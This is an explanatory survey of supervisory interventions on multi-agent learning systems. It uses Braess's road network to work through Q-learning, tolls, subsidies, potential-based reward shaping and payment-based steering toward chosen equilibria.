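# Supervisory interventions on populations of learning agents

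## Learning agents, supervisors and the points where a supervisor can act

A learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour in response to the rewards it receives. Trading programs, navigation software and the controllers on a power grid can all work this way. When many agents learn at once, each to increase its own reward, the best behaviour for each depends on what the others are doing. Together they can settle into a pattern that is bad for all of them or for people outside the system. One or more supervisors observe the agents and can intervene to serve a goal for the system as a whole. A supervisor may be a traffic authority, a marketplace operator or another program.

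Work on supervisory interventions comes from game theory, economics and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Researchers in these fields use different names, such as "mechanism design", "governance" and "steering", for much the same activity. They make different assumptions about how well the agents reason and how much of the system the supervisor can change.

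### The game the agents play

The standard model of agents acting together in a changing environment is the stochastic game. It consists of a set of agents, a set of environment states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, and a transition function. At every step, all agents act simultaneously. The current state and the combined actions determine each agent's reward and, through the transition function, the probability of each possible next state. *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems* (Oesterle, 2024) uses a version in which each agent receives only a partial observation of the state. An agent's policy is its rule for turning observations into actions.

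Learning sits outside this model. The game specifies what follows from the agents' actions, and a learning rule then changes their policies between steps. One of the simplest is Q-learning, which Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, apply to route choice. The agent keeps one number $Q(a)$ for each action $a$, its running estimate of what that action pays. After taking $a$ and receiving reward $r$, it updates

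$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,(r - Q(a)),$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 1$ only the last trip counts. At $\alpha = 0.01$ the estimate needs something like a hundred trips to catch up with a change. Most of the time the agent picks the action with the best estimate, and with a small probability it picks at random, so that it keeps exploring.

All the agents are learning at the same time, so an action that earned one of them a high reward earlier may earn a low one now. Proofs that Q-learning finds the best policy assume that the environment's probabilities and rewards do not change, and Oesterle points out that no known reinforcement learning algorithm always converges without that assumption.

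An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Social welfare, a common choice for the supervisor's goal, is the sum of all agents' payoffs. Each agent compares only its own payoffs across its options and ignores its effect on the others, so an equilibrium may not maximise social welfare, though sometimes it does. The price of anarchy measures this gap as the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest attainable total cost. A value of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium attains the lowest possible total cost.

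### Braess's road network

Dietrich Braess noticed in 1968 that a new road can slow everyone down. In a common version of his example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End each morning, either through A or through B. The links Start–A and B–End are narrow, and each takes one minute for every 100 cars that use it. The links Start–B and A–End are wide, and each takes 45 minutes however many cars use it.

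With no connection between A and B, the drivers split evenly. Each narrow link carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, so every trip takes 65 minutes. If one route had more cars, it would be slower, and its drivers would save time by switching.

Now suppose a shortcut opens from A to B that takes no time. A driver at Start can reach B directly in 45 minutes, or through A in at most 40, since the narrow link never carries more than 4,000 cars. A driver at A can reach End directly in 45 minutes, or through B in at most 40. The shortcut is therefore faster whatever the other drivers do. Everyone takes it, both narrow links carry all 4,000 cars, and the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. If one driver switches back to an old route while the others keep using the shortcut, that driver's trip takes 85 minutes.

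No driver has made a mistake, but each ignores the delay they cause others. One more car on a narrow link adds a hundredth of a minute to the trip of every car on it. With 4,000 cars, that comes to 40 minutes of other people's time, as much as the driver spends on the link.

The best attainable pattern keeps some drivers on the shortcut. Let $x$ drivers use it while the rest split evenly between the old routes. Each narrow link then carries $2000 + x/2$ cars, and the total travel time is

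$$2\cdot\frac{(2000 + x/2)^2}{100} + 45\,(4000 - x).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $(2000 + x/2)/50 = 45$, hence 2,250 cars on each narrow link and $x = 500$. At that load, a driver's own 22.5 minutes on the narrow link plus the 22.5 minutes of delay to others equal the 45 minutes of the wide link. The 500 drivers on the shortcut need 45 minutes and the other 3,500 need 67.5, for an average of 64.69. This is not an equilibrium, because any of the 3,500 could cut their trip to about 45 minutes by switching to the shortcut. Someone therefore has to maintain this split.

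| Pattern | Drivers on the shortcut | Individual times (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium with the shortcut | 4,000 | 80 | 80 |
| Equilibrium without it | 0 | 65 | 65 |
| Best attainable | 500 | 45 or 67.5 | 64.69 |

The price of anarchy with the shortcut open is 80/64.69, or about 1.24.

### What learners do on such a network

These benchmarks describe drivers who are already at equilibrium. Whether learners get there is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the learner. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *D3C*, simulated a version with four drivers. When each driver followed the gradient of its own travel time, the group settled at 80 minutes instead of 65. (With four drivers 65 is the true optimum, because the ideal share for the shortcut, one in eight, would be half a driver.)

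Q-learners are less predictable. Carissimo and colleagues ran 100 of them for 100,000 rounds on a network of the same shape, where the average travel time is 2 at equilibrium and 1.5 at best. Depending on the learning rates, the population either settled at the equilibrium or cycled, with the average travel time dropping suddenly towards the optimum and then rising slowly again. The cycles occur because an agent that learns only from the route it took has out-of-date estimates for routes it hasn't taken recently. When agents also received prompt feedback on those routes, the simulated populations cycled less and did worse. Fast learners, with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8, did best on average.

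Relying on this would be unwise. If each agent's owner picks $\alpha$ separately, the best reply to a population at 0.6 is about 0.01, and Carissimo and colleagues found no common value that a single owner would do best to keep.

People also fall somewhat short of the equilibrium. In a laboratory experiment by Rapoport and colleagues (2009), 18 players chose routes for 40 rounds on a network where the equilibrium again puts everyone on the shortcut. On average, 14.8 players took it. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing Games* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) simulates the same game with two standard types of no-regret learner, agents whose average payoff ends up no worse than that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. On average, 13.8 agents of one type and 13.9 of the other took the shortcut.

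Average outcomes can hide differences between groups of agents. In *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) gave 200 simulated commuters two different starting points. When both groups learned at the same rate, the total cost ended between the optimum and the equilibrium, and neither group had a lasting advantage. When one group learned faster, it got shorter trips and kept them, although the total cost hardly changed. They also define a Price of Learning, which is the expected total cost at a given point in learning divided by the lowest attainable cost. In their model of the Amsterdam metro, the price of anarchy is exactly 1, so an analysis of equilibria alone would show a supervisor no reason to intervene. Yet with very unequal learning rates, the Price of Learning stayed well above 1 for thousands of steps.

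### What an intervention consists of

An intervention is a change the supervisor makes. Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, writes it as a triple,

$$\sigma_t = \langle \mathcal{I}_t,\ \text{type},\ \theta_t \rangle,$$

where $\mathcal{I}_t$ is the set of targets at time $t$ and $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters. On the road network, a charge of two euros for using the shortcut has all 4,000 drivers as its targets, an incentive as its type and two euros as its parameter.

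Alqithami lists three types of intervention as part of a larger monitoring system: reward shaping (adding a bonus or penalty to an agent's reward), policy patches (adding components to an agent that block or correct particular actions) and link throttling (weakening or cutting communication between chosen agents). The supervisor targets the agents with the highest estimated responsibility for recent events, an estimate called attribution. Other supervisors need other types, but the same triple applies to them, and it separates decisions that can go wrong independently. For example, a supervisor might impose a sensible charge on the wrong drivers, or set a charge too small to matter.

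A supervisor can also target agents other than those whose behaviour is the problem. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an intervention on one agent that changes its behaviour and so alters what all the others face. The road network has a mild form of this. Each car that leaves a narrow link saves every remaining car there a hundredth of a minute, whether or not the supervisor contacts the other drivers.

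### Where the supervisor can act

Oesterle starts from the loop in which agents observe the environment and act on it. A supervisor that is part of neither the environment nor an agent can only act between them, by changing what reaches the agents or what their actions do. In a partially observable stochastic game, this means it can act on observations, rewards, available actions and transitions. Supervisors can also act on communication links and the agents' own policies.

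| Point of action | What the supervisor changes | An example on the road network |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | What an agent sees of the state | The travel times that a navigation app displays |
| Rewards | What an agent earns or pays | A charge on the shortcut |
| Available actions | What an agent may do | A closed shortcut |
| Transitions | How the environment reaches its next state | A crew that clears breakdowns before the next morning |
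| Communication links | Which agents can reach each other, and how well | Slower traffic reports between certain cars |
| Agents' policies | The decision rule inside an agent | A routing override installed in the car |

Oesterle considers interventions on observations and transitions somewhat artificial, with little use in real systems. This seems fair for transitions, since a supervisor who can change them has usually rebuilt part of the environment. But it is out of date for observations, because agents built on language models act on text that somebody has to compose. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025) presents a supervising agent that, among other things, shortens and cleans up overly long or noisy observations before other agents read them.

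The routing simulations of Goodyear and colleagues show how much agents' choices can depend on how feedback is presented. They had 18 agents running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, play the game with the shortcut, and varied only how the prompt presented past rounds. When the prompt gave a full transcript of everyone's choices and raw payoffs, an average of 4.7 agents took the shortcut. When it gave a short summary of the agent's own choices and its regret (how much better the best route would have done), the average was 17.7. The summary was more useful feedback and brought the agents closer to equilibrium, which is the bad outcome in this game.

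Link throttling has its own row because it acts on a connection between agents, and because a network operator may control only the connections. It could also count as a change to observations, since all communication in the formal model passes through the environment.

A policy patch and a restriction can look identical from outside, since the car does not take the shortcut in either case, but they require different access. A restriction applies at the boundary between agent and environment, so it works even if the supervisor has never seen the agent's code. A patch must be installed inside the agent, which independent owners may refuse to allow.

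### Goals, means and rules that adapt

Oesterle separates a supervisor's goal from the mechanism for achieving it. The distinction is easy to miss when social welfare is the only goal mentioned. If the traffic authority wants to minimize the longest trip instead of the average, having 500 drivers on the shortcut becomes worse than having no shortcut, because 3,500 people need 67.5 minutes when everybody could have needed 65. The authority has the same options under either goal, but the better option changes. Gemp and colleagues accordingly define an egalitarian price of anarchy, based on the worst-off agent, alongside the usual one based on the sum.

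The means of intervention can be static or adaptive. A static rule stays as the supervisor first set it, while an adaptive rule changes with what the supervisor observes, either in reaction to behaviour or in anticipation of it. Permanently closing the shortcut is a static rule. It saves each driver 15 minutes on a working day, but on a holiday when only 2,000 people drive, it lengthens each trip from 40 minutes to 55. With the shortcut open, all 2,000 would use it, and 40 minutes is the best attainable result.

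A supervisor that adapts its rules faces a further difficulty because it is learning alongside the agents, whose behaviour shifts in response to its changes. Oesterle suggests that it should revise its restrictions only after observing the effect of the current ones for long enough. The time needed depends on how fast the agents learn, which the supervisor may not know.

### Two neighbouring problems

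Economists have studied a closely related task called mechanism design. The designer cannot control the agents' private information or actions. According to *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026), the designer instead uses a decision rule, which restricts the possible outcomes, and a transfer rule, which assigns payments, rewards or penalties. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the classical approach as fixing the desired outcome and solving for the rules, "taking equilibrium behaviour for granted". This approach assumes that the agents reason their way to the equilibrium, so the designer only has to make sure that the equilibrium is a good one.

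A supervisor of learning agents cannot assume that they are in equilibrium. They may reach it late or never, as the cycling Q-learners show, and their losses along the way still count. Some of the theory's best tools also depend on this assumption. For example, the revelation principle lets a designer consider only rules under which agents truthfully report what they know, because any other mechanism can be converted into one that takes the agents' reports and plays their equilibrium strategies for them. This argument does not apply to agents that are still learning, because they do not yet have equilibrium strategies for the mechanism to play.

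The boundary is not sharp, though. In *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, by Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), the mechanism starts with no knowledge of the agents' beliefs, estimates them over repeated rounds, and reduces payments as the estimates improve, while keeping reports truthful with high probability. The mechanism learns, but the agents are rational from the start. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) drops the assumption of full rationality. Its agent follows instructions, but the agent's performance depends on the information it gets, so much of the designer's work is choosing what to reveal.

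Training a team that shares one reward is a different task again. If all 4,000 drivers minimised total travel time, their interests would not conflict, and the only remaining problem would be finding the pattern with 500 on the shortcut. A good deal of multi-agent reinforcement learning has this form. It requires someone who can write the agents' reward functions, and often someone who can pool their observations during training. A supervisor usually faces agents that belong to other people and keep maximising their own rewards. Some cases are intermediate. In the model that Alqithami uses, an agent's reward is a private part plus $\lambda$ times a social part, where $\lambda$ ranges from 0 to 1.

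### Control strength, performance loss and intervention cost

Whether a supervisor is doing too much or too little depends on three quantities that are easy to confuse. Control strength is how much an intervention changes what agents earn, see or may do, and how many agents it affects. Performance loss is the gap between the system's result and the best attainable one. Intervention cost is what the supervisor spends on payments, monitoring, computation and communication.

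On the road network, these measures rank the interventions differently. With no supervisor, control strength and intervention cost are zero and the performance loss is 15.31 minutes per driver. A barrier across the shortcut reduces the loss to 0.31 minutes and costs almost nothing, but it takes an option away from all 4,000 drivers. An official who admits exactly 500 cars to the shortcut each morning and splits the rest evenly eliminates the loss. This scheme is less restrictive than the barrier because 500 drivers can still use the shortcut, but it costs far more to run because someone has to count cars, choose the 500 and direct everyone else.

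The formal objective in Alqithami covers two of the three. The supervisor minimises the long-run rate at which agents violate norms the system's designers have declared, subject to one cap on the loss of social performance and another on expected intervention cost. That cost includes computing time, transmitted data and any monetary or regulatory penalty for altering incentives. Control strength has no term of its own, so two interventions that stay within both caps and produce the same violation rate rank equally, even if one acts on ten agents and the other on all of them.

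Oesterle argues, on partly ethical and partly practical grounds, that less intervention is better, all else being equal. A supervisor who does not know the agents' preferences cannot choose well on their behalf. Participants may leave a system that gives them little freedom. And many agents, each solving its own problem, can do work that a single central optimiser might be unable to replicate. However, there is no common unit for comparing how much different interventions control agents. It is far from obvious, for example, whether closing a route is a stronger form of control than charging two euros or displaying travel times selectively.

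## Changing rewards with taxes, subsidies and penalties

A supervisor that can pay or charge agents leaves their options and learning rules alone and changes what their actions earn. If agent $i$ earns $r_i(s,a)$ when the agents take the combined action $a$ in state $s$, it now earns

$$\tilde r_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + p_i(s,a),$$

where $p_i$ is the incentive, positive for a subsidy and negative for a tax or penalty. Many incentives, such as tolls, depend only on the state and the agent's own action.

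### How a payment changes behaviour

The agent learns from the sum, so the incentive enters the Q-learning rule for route choice next to the reward:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,(r + p(a) - Q(a)).$$

Suppose all 4,000 drivers on the Braess network use the shortcut, and count each minute of travel as a reward of −1. A driver's estimates are then −80 for the shortcut and −85 for either old route. The supervisor puts a toll worth 22.5 minutes on the shortcut, so the next trip has a reward of −102.5. With $\alpha = 0.1$, and as long as the other drivers keep using the shortcut, the driver's estimate for it falls to −82.25 after one trip, −84.28 after two and −86.10 after three. On the fourth morning the driver takes an old route. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the driver switches after 26 trips.

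Taxes and subsidies therefore affect this kind of learner differently, even when they create the same gap in reward between two actions. A tax on a popular action changes the agent's estimate of that action every time the agent takes it, while a subsidy for an unpopular action has no effect until the agent happens to try it.

### Bonuses that leave the equilibria unchanged

Programmers often add rewards just to help an agent learn faster. A robot that earns a reward only when it reaches a distant goal may wander for a long time before it learns anything. Small bonuses along the way can guide it, but it may learn to collect bonuses instead of reaching the goal.

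Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that avoids this risk. The programmer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state. An agent that moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ then receives the bonus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for every step it lies in the future. The theorem is that adding $F$ leaves the agent's optimal policies unchanged. The reason is that the bonuses cancel over time. Along any sequence of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ their discounted sum is

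$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0),$$

because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first. (In a task that ends, the final state must have potential zero.) The total depends on where the agent starts and on nothing it does afterwards.

The same argument carries over to games. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) shows that, when the other agents' policies are held fixed, shaping lowers the return of each of an agent's policies by the same amount, so the agent's best replies stay the same and so do the Nash equilibria. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) also proves a converse, that for any other bonus based on successive states there may be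 a game whose equilibria it changes, though such a bonus can still be harmless in a particular game.

Potential-based shaping can nevertheless affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko prove that it has the same effect on a Q-learner as adding the potential $\Phi(s)$ to its initial estimates, and learners with different initial estimates explore differently. They tested this with two Q-learners in a game where the first agent's opening move leads either to a safe payoff of 9 or to a second stage, in which the agents earn 10 if they choose the same action and lose 10 otherwise.

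Without shaping, the pairs reached the payoff of 10 in 72% of cases. A potential that rose along the path to that payoff raised the rate to 100%. A potential that rose towards the mismatch lowered the rate to zero, but those pairs settled on the safe payoff, which is also an equilibrium. They settled after 10,000 rounds, compared with 29,000 for the unshaped pairs. Only a bonus without the potential form made agents settle on the mismatch. It gave 30 for a mismatch, for a net reward of 30 − 10 = 20, which is more than the payoff of 10.

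Potential-based shaping does not help on the Braess network. With the shortcut open, the only equilibrium has every driver taking the shortcut, and the shaping preserves that equilibrium. Any bonus that drivers received for reaching B by the wide link would be cancelled by the time they reached End.

### Incentives that change the game

To remove a bad equilibrium, a supervisor has to use incentives that the theorem does not cover. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, both earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. If each player instead receives the sum of both payoffs, each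 gets 6 when both cooperate, 5 when only one defects and 2 when both defect. Mutual cooperation then becomes the only equilibrium.

Such incentives are not guaranteed to be free of side effects. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reward design to bonuses without the potential form. In one famous case, an agent riding a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles because it received a bonus for approaching its goal and no penalty for moving away.

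With several agents, it also matters who receives the bonus. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) trained two simulated cooks in kitchens separated by a counter, so that one had to pass ingredients to the other. The standard bonuses include 3 points for putting an ingredient in the pot, which go only to the cook who puts it there. The pair did not learn to cooperate under these bonuses, but did when the same bonuses were split equally between them.

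### Tolls on the Braess network

For road traffic, economists have a standard recipe: charge each driver for the delay that the driver imposes on others. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) gives this marginal-cost toll for a road with $n$ drivers and travel time $\ell(n)$ as

$$\tau(n) = (n-1)\,\big(\ell(n) - \ell(n-1)\big),$$

which is the number of other drivers times the delay that one more car causes each of them. On a narrow link $\ell(n) = n/100$, so the toll is $(n-1)/100$ minutes, or practically $n/100$. At the optimum each narrow link carries 2,250 cars and the toll is worth 22.5 minutes. The wide links and the shortcut cost nothing, because an extra car does not slow them down.

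With these tolls, the optimum is an equilibrium, because no driver gains by switching routes. A driver on the shortcut uses both narrow links, travels for 45 minutes and pays tolls equivalent to another 45, for a total of 90. A driver on an old route travels for 67.5 minutes and pays the equivalent of 22.5, which also totals 90. Unless drivers get the toll money back in some form, they are all worse off than before the supervisor intervened, when the trip took 80 minutes and there were no tolls.

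The supervisor can achieve the same split while charging drivers less, because their choice depends only on the difference in cost between routes. Under marginal-cost tolls, every driver pays 22.5, which doesn't affect the choice of route, and shortcut drivers pay another 22.5. The supervisor can drop the common charge and keep only a toll of 22.5 on the shortcut. Shortcut drivers then bear a total cost of 45 + 22.5 = 67.5, the same as drivers on the old routes.

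A subsidy of 22.5 for everyone who stays off the shortcut would also create the right difference, but the supervisor would pay 3,500 drivers every morning instead of charging 500. The table gives amounts per driver in minutes, and its last column assumes that all drivers share the revenue or the bill equally.

| Incentive | Borne by each driver, before sharing | Average revenue per driver | Borne after equal sharing |
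|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 22.5 on each narrow link | 90 | 25.31 | 64.69 |
| 22.5 on the shortcut | 67.5 | 2.81 | 64.69 |
| Subsidy of 22.5 for avoiding the shortcut | 45 | −19.69 | 64.69 |

If the supervisor returns the money, all three schemes leave every driver slightly better off than closing the shortcut, which makes each trip 65 minutes. If it keeps the money, drivers would prefer the closure to either toll. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) describes a general result by Cole and colleagues that, if tolls count as a cost, marginal-cost tolls do not improve the equilibrium on any network where travel times rise linearly with traffic, such as the Braess network.

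Oesterle makes the related criticism that marginal-cost tolls are always zero on a road whose travel time does not depend on traffic, such as the shortcut. The supervisor therefore has to discourage its use indirectly, through high tolls on the roads that lead to and from it. This is a fair objection to marginal-cost tolls but not to tolls in general, since the supervisor can charge for the shortcut directly.

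A toll also works better than a barrier when traffic changes. On the holiday with 2,000 drivers, a barrier only lengthens trips. With the toll of 22.5, all the drivers still take the shortcut, because it costs them 62.5 including the toll and an old route would cost 65.

### Whether learners reach the optimum

Agents may not reach the optimum even when it is an equilibrium. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) shows that with a finite number of drivers, marginal-cost tolls always make the optimum an equilibrium, but they can leave other equilibria in place or create new ones. In the worst case over all networks, the worst equilibrium with these tolls is further from the optimum than the worst equilibrium without tolls. On a fixed network, the problem shrinks as the number of drivers grows. It matters more in systems with few agents, where a supervisor that relied on marginal-cost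 tolls might make outcomes worse.

The evidence for large populations is more encouraging. *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First-Order Payoff Modifications* (2025) simulates a network like Braess's. Without a toll, half the population takes the middle route at equilibrium, and the average payoff is −8.5. The supervisor adds a toll on that route that rises while people use it and otherwise slowly decays. Three populations with different learning rules and starting points all converged to an equilibrium with almost nobody on the middle route and an average payoff of about −8. The supervisor did not have to calculate the right toll in advance, because the toll kept rising until behaviour changed.

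### A subsidy against pollution

Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, simulates an agent that moves along a line towards a goal and whose only objective is to arrive quickly. It can take a fast action that pollutes heavily, a slow action that pollutes moderately, or a detour that takes extra time but removes pollution. Pollution accumulates from step to step and harms a second party, the principal, who can pay the agent but cannot choose its actions.

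Helou compared two versions of the experiment, both with an agent that used Q-learning. Without payments, the agent overwhelmingly chose the fast action, pollution persisted and social welfare stayed low. In the other version, the principal paid a flat subsidy for each detour, set to offset the agent's loss from taking it and not varying with pollution. The agent then took more detours early in each run, average pollution at the end of a run fell and average welfare rose. Helou plots these changes but does not quantify them, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but gives little information about its size. It also involves only one learning agent, so it does not test the subsidy on agents that react to one another.

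In Helou's theoretical method, the principal starts without knowing the agent's preferences and proceeds in two phases. In the first phase, it finds the smallest payment that makes the agent choose each action in each state. To do this, it offers a fixed payment for many rounds, observes whether the agent usually takes the action, then raises or lowers the offer, halving the range of possible values each time. In the second phase, it pays these amounts and learns which actions are best for the principal.

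This second phase serves both parties because of how the payments are set. In a single decision, the smallest sufficient payment for action $a$ is what the agent gives up by choosing it, $\max_{a'} r_{\text{agent}}(a') - r_{\text{agent}}(a)$. After paying it, the principal keeps

$$r_{\text{principal}}(a) + r_{\text{agent}}(a) - \max_{a'} r_{\text{agent}}(a').$$

The last term is the same for every action, so the principal does best for itself by choosing the action with the highest total welfare. Helou's theorem extends this idea to many states. The average welfare shortfall per round tends to zero if the agent's own average regret tends to zero whatever payments it receives, and if the agent visits every state often enough for the principal to test its offers.

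The theorem's first condition is stronger than it looks because it excludes agents with foresight, which might refuse a fair offer in the first phase to collect a higher payment throughout the second. The condition measures regret against the payments that the principal actually offered, so such a refusal adds to the agent's regret even if it raises later payments.

### What payment assumes

Oesterle, who favours restrictions over payments, argues that governing by reward relies on assumptions that often fail. Agents must respond to payment in roughly similar ways, and the supervisor must have enough money to keep paying or enough power to keep punishing. Agents that anticipate the supervisor's policy can also exploit it.

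Comparability easily fails on the road network because drivers may value time differently. Suppose the shortcut toll is 4.50 euros, which is worth 22.5 minutes to a driver who values a minute at 20 cents. If half of the drivers value a minute at 40 cents, the toll is worth only 11.25 minutes to them, and all 2,000 of them take the shortcut. Each narrow link then carries 3,000 cars. The shortcut takes 60 minutes and the old routes take 75, so the average is 67.5 minutes, which is longer than it would be with the shortcut closed. A toll of 9 euros would restore the optimum, but only drivers who value a minute at 40 cents would then use the shortcut.

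Oesterle's simulations show the same unfairness. On a random network with 59 junctions, tolls and the closure of one road each cut the average travel time by about 3%. With tolls, agents who cared more about money had longer trips, while the closure affected all groups about equally. On a second family of networks, tolls sometimes disadvantaged the agents who cared less about money, so a supervisor could not tell in advance which group tolls would put at a disadvantage.

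One response is to choose tolls that work tolerably well for all drivers. According to *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls in Congestion Games* (2021), Brown and Marden proved that if a supervisor knows only the lowest and highest sensitivity to tolls, $S_L$ and $S_U$, the best multiple of the marginal-cost toll is $1/\sqrt{S_L S_U}$. This treats all drivers as if their sensitivity were the geometric mean of the two extremes. The result covers a class of networks in which drivers use every road even without tolls, so it excludes the Braess network, where nobody uses the wide links.

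Another response is to fit the incentive to each agent. *Adaptive Incentive Design* (Ratliff and Fiez, 2018) gives an algorithm that lets a planner estimate how agents make decisions while adjusting their incentives, and proves that it converges under certain conditions. *Behavioral Analytics for Myopic Agents* (2017) computes incentives for many agents from their past behaviour, subject to a budget. In the example above, a supervisor could charge one group 4.50 euros and the other 9 euros. Each group would then value its toll the same as 22.5 minutes of its time, and neither would have the shortcut to itself.

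Personal prices address the objection about comparability but make exploitation easier, because a driver who can pass as someone with little money pays half as much. In *Managing multiple agents by automatically adjusting incentives*, Akatsuka, Teramoto and Courville (2024) describe a manager program that learns what to pay each of three simulated factories. They assume that the factories are naive learners and warn that cleverer agents might try to exploit the manager.

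In their experiment, factories could buy parts from a cheap supplier with little capacity or an expensive one with plenty. Without the manager's payments, the factories mostly ordered from the cheap supplier, which delayed the whole supply chain. With the payments, they ordered more from the expensive one, and their average reward, excluding the payments, rose from 0.505 to 0.617. The payments added only another 0.008, about 7% of the gain, so an organisation that shared in the factories' profits could afford them.

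Whether the supervisor needs funds depends on the form of the incentive. The subsidy on the Braess network costs the equivalent of 78,750 minutes every morning, whereas the toll on the shortcut brings in 11,250 minutes' worth. The supervisor can return the toll money, as long as each driver's refund does not depend on their own route. If 4,000 drivers share the refund equally, each payer gets back a negligible part of their own toll. With only four drivers, each payer gets back a quarter, so the supervisor would have to set a higher toll to get the same effect.

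Changing the reward also works only if the agent learns from the payment. A supervisor can charge a car's owner a toll, but the toll will not affect the car's routing program unless the owner has included it in the program's reward. Oesterle notes that incentives are useless against agents who do not react to them.

Finally, the supervisor must be able to see the actions it taxes or rewards. The simple toll needs only one camera on the shortcut, while marginal-cost tolls need one on each narrow link. In other systems the relevant action may be hidden, a problem economists call moral hazard. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* lists this among the open questions for systems of AI agents, along with how to enforce audits when an agent's output looks abnormal. If Helou's principal could observe only the level of pollution, it could still reward a single agent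 for a reduction, but with a hundred agents it could not tell which of them had taken the detour.

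## Steering agents to a chosen equilibrium with small payments

The toll on the Braess shortcut has to stay in place permanently, because without it the best split of drivers is not an equilibrium. In other systems a good equilibrium already exists, but the agents have settled on a worse one. The supervisor then only has to pay them to move to the better one, which is called steering. Once they are there, no agent gains by switching on its own, so the payments can shrink almost to nothing.

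### Promises that never come due

In the stag hunt, the standard example, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each earns 4. A hunter who chooses hare earns 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone earns 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, since in either case a hunter who switched alone would earn less.

Now suppose a supervisor promises 3.10 to anyone who hunts stag alone.

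| A hunter's choice | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hare | 3 | 3 |
| Stag, without the promise | 4 | 0 |
| Stag, with the promise | 4 | 3.10 |

With the promise, hunting stag earns a hunter more whatever the other hunter does, so it is a dominant action. Two hunters who see this both hunt stag, and the supervisor pays nothing.

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, worked out the general theory. Their supervisor cannot change the rules, forbid actions or charge anyone. It can only promise non-negative payments that depend on what the agents do. They assume very little about the agents, only that none of them uses an action when another is never worse and sometimes better. The lowest price of securing an outcome $z$ is then

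$$k(z) = \sum_i \max_{x_i}\big(U_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - U_i(z_i, z_{-i})\big),$$

where $U_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff and $z_{-i}$ is what the others do in $z$. In words, the price is the total of what each agent could gain by deviating alone. Promises for cases in which somebody else deviates are free, because those cases do not arise, so the supervisor can make them as large as it needs. It has to pay only for the temptation that remains when everyone else complies. At an equilibrium there is none, so an outcome has a price of zero exactly when it is an equilibrium.

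The formula also shows where steering cannot help. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, each player could gain 2 by abandoning mutual cooperation, so sustaining cooperation costs 4 per round. On the Braess network, steering drivers to the best split costs as much per day as the subsidy, since both compensate every driver on the old routes for staying off the shortcut.

Even when the supervisor expects to pay nothing, the agents must believe that it would pay, and it must be able to see what they did. It will have to pay if an agent malfunctions, and agents may also collude to collect the payment. In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, two agents choose between a fast machine, worth 6 to a lone user, and a slow one, worth 4. Sharing a machine halves its value to each. The supervisor promises 10 to agent 1 if both choose the fast machine and 10 to agent 2 if both choose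 the slow one. This makes "fast" dominant for agent 1 and "slow" dominant for agent 2, so the supervisor pays nothing. But if the two agree to share the fast machine, they collect 3 + 3 + 10 = 16 between them instead of 10. The stag hunt promise is safer against collusion because a pair that split up to collect it would earn 3 + 3.10 between them, less than the 8 from hunting stag together. The same is true of any promise below 5.

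Private information is a harder obstacle. If the agents know which of several games they are playing and the supervisor does not, the same promise has to work in all of them. Monderer and Tennenholtz give a case in which no promise of any size works, because it would have to favour an action by at least 7 in one game and disfavour the same action by at least 1 in another.

### No-regret learners

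Learning agents do not inspect a table of payoffs and discard the inferior actions. They find out from experience, so a theory of steering needs an assumption about how well they learn. The usual one concerns regret. If $u^t(a)$ is what action $a$ would have earned in round $t$, given what the others did, and $a^t$ is the action the agent took, its regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R(T) = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(u^t(a) - u^t(a^t)\big).$$

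A no-regret learner is one whose average regret $R(T)/T$ tends to zero, or below, for every possible sequence of payoffs.

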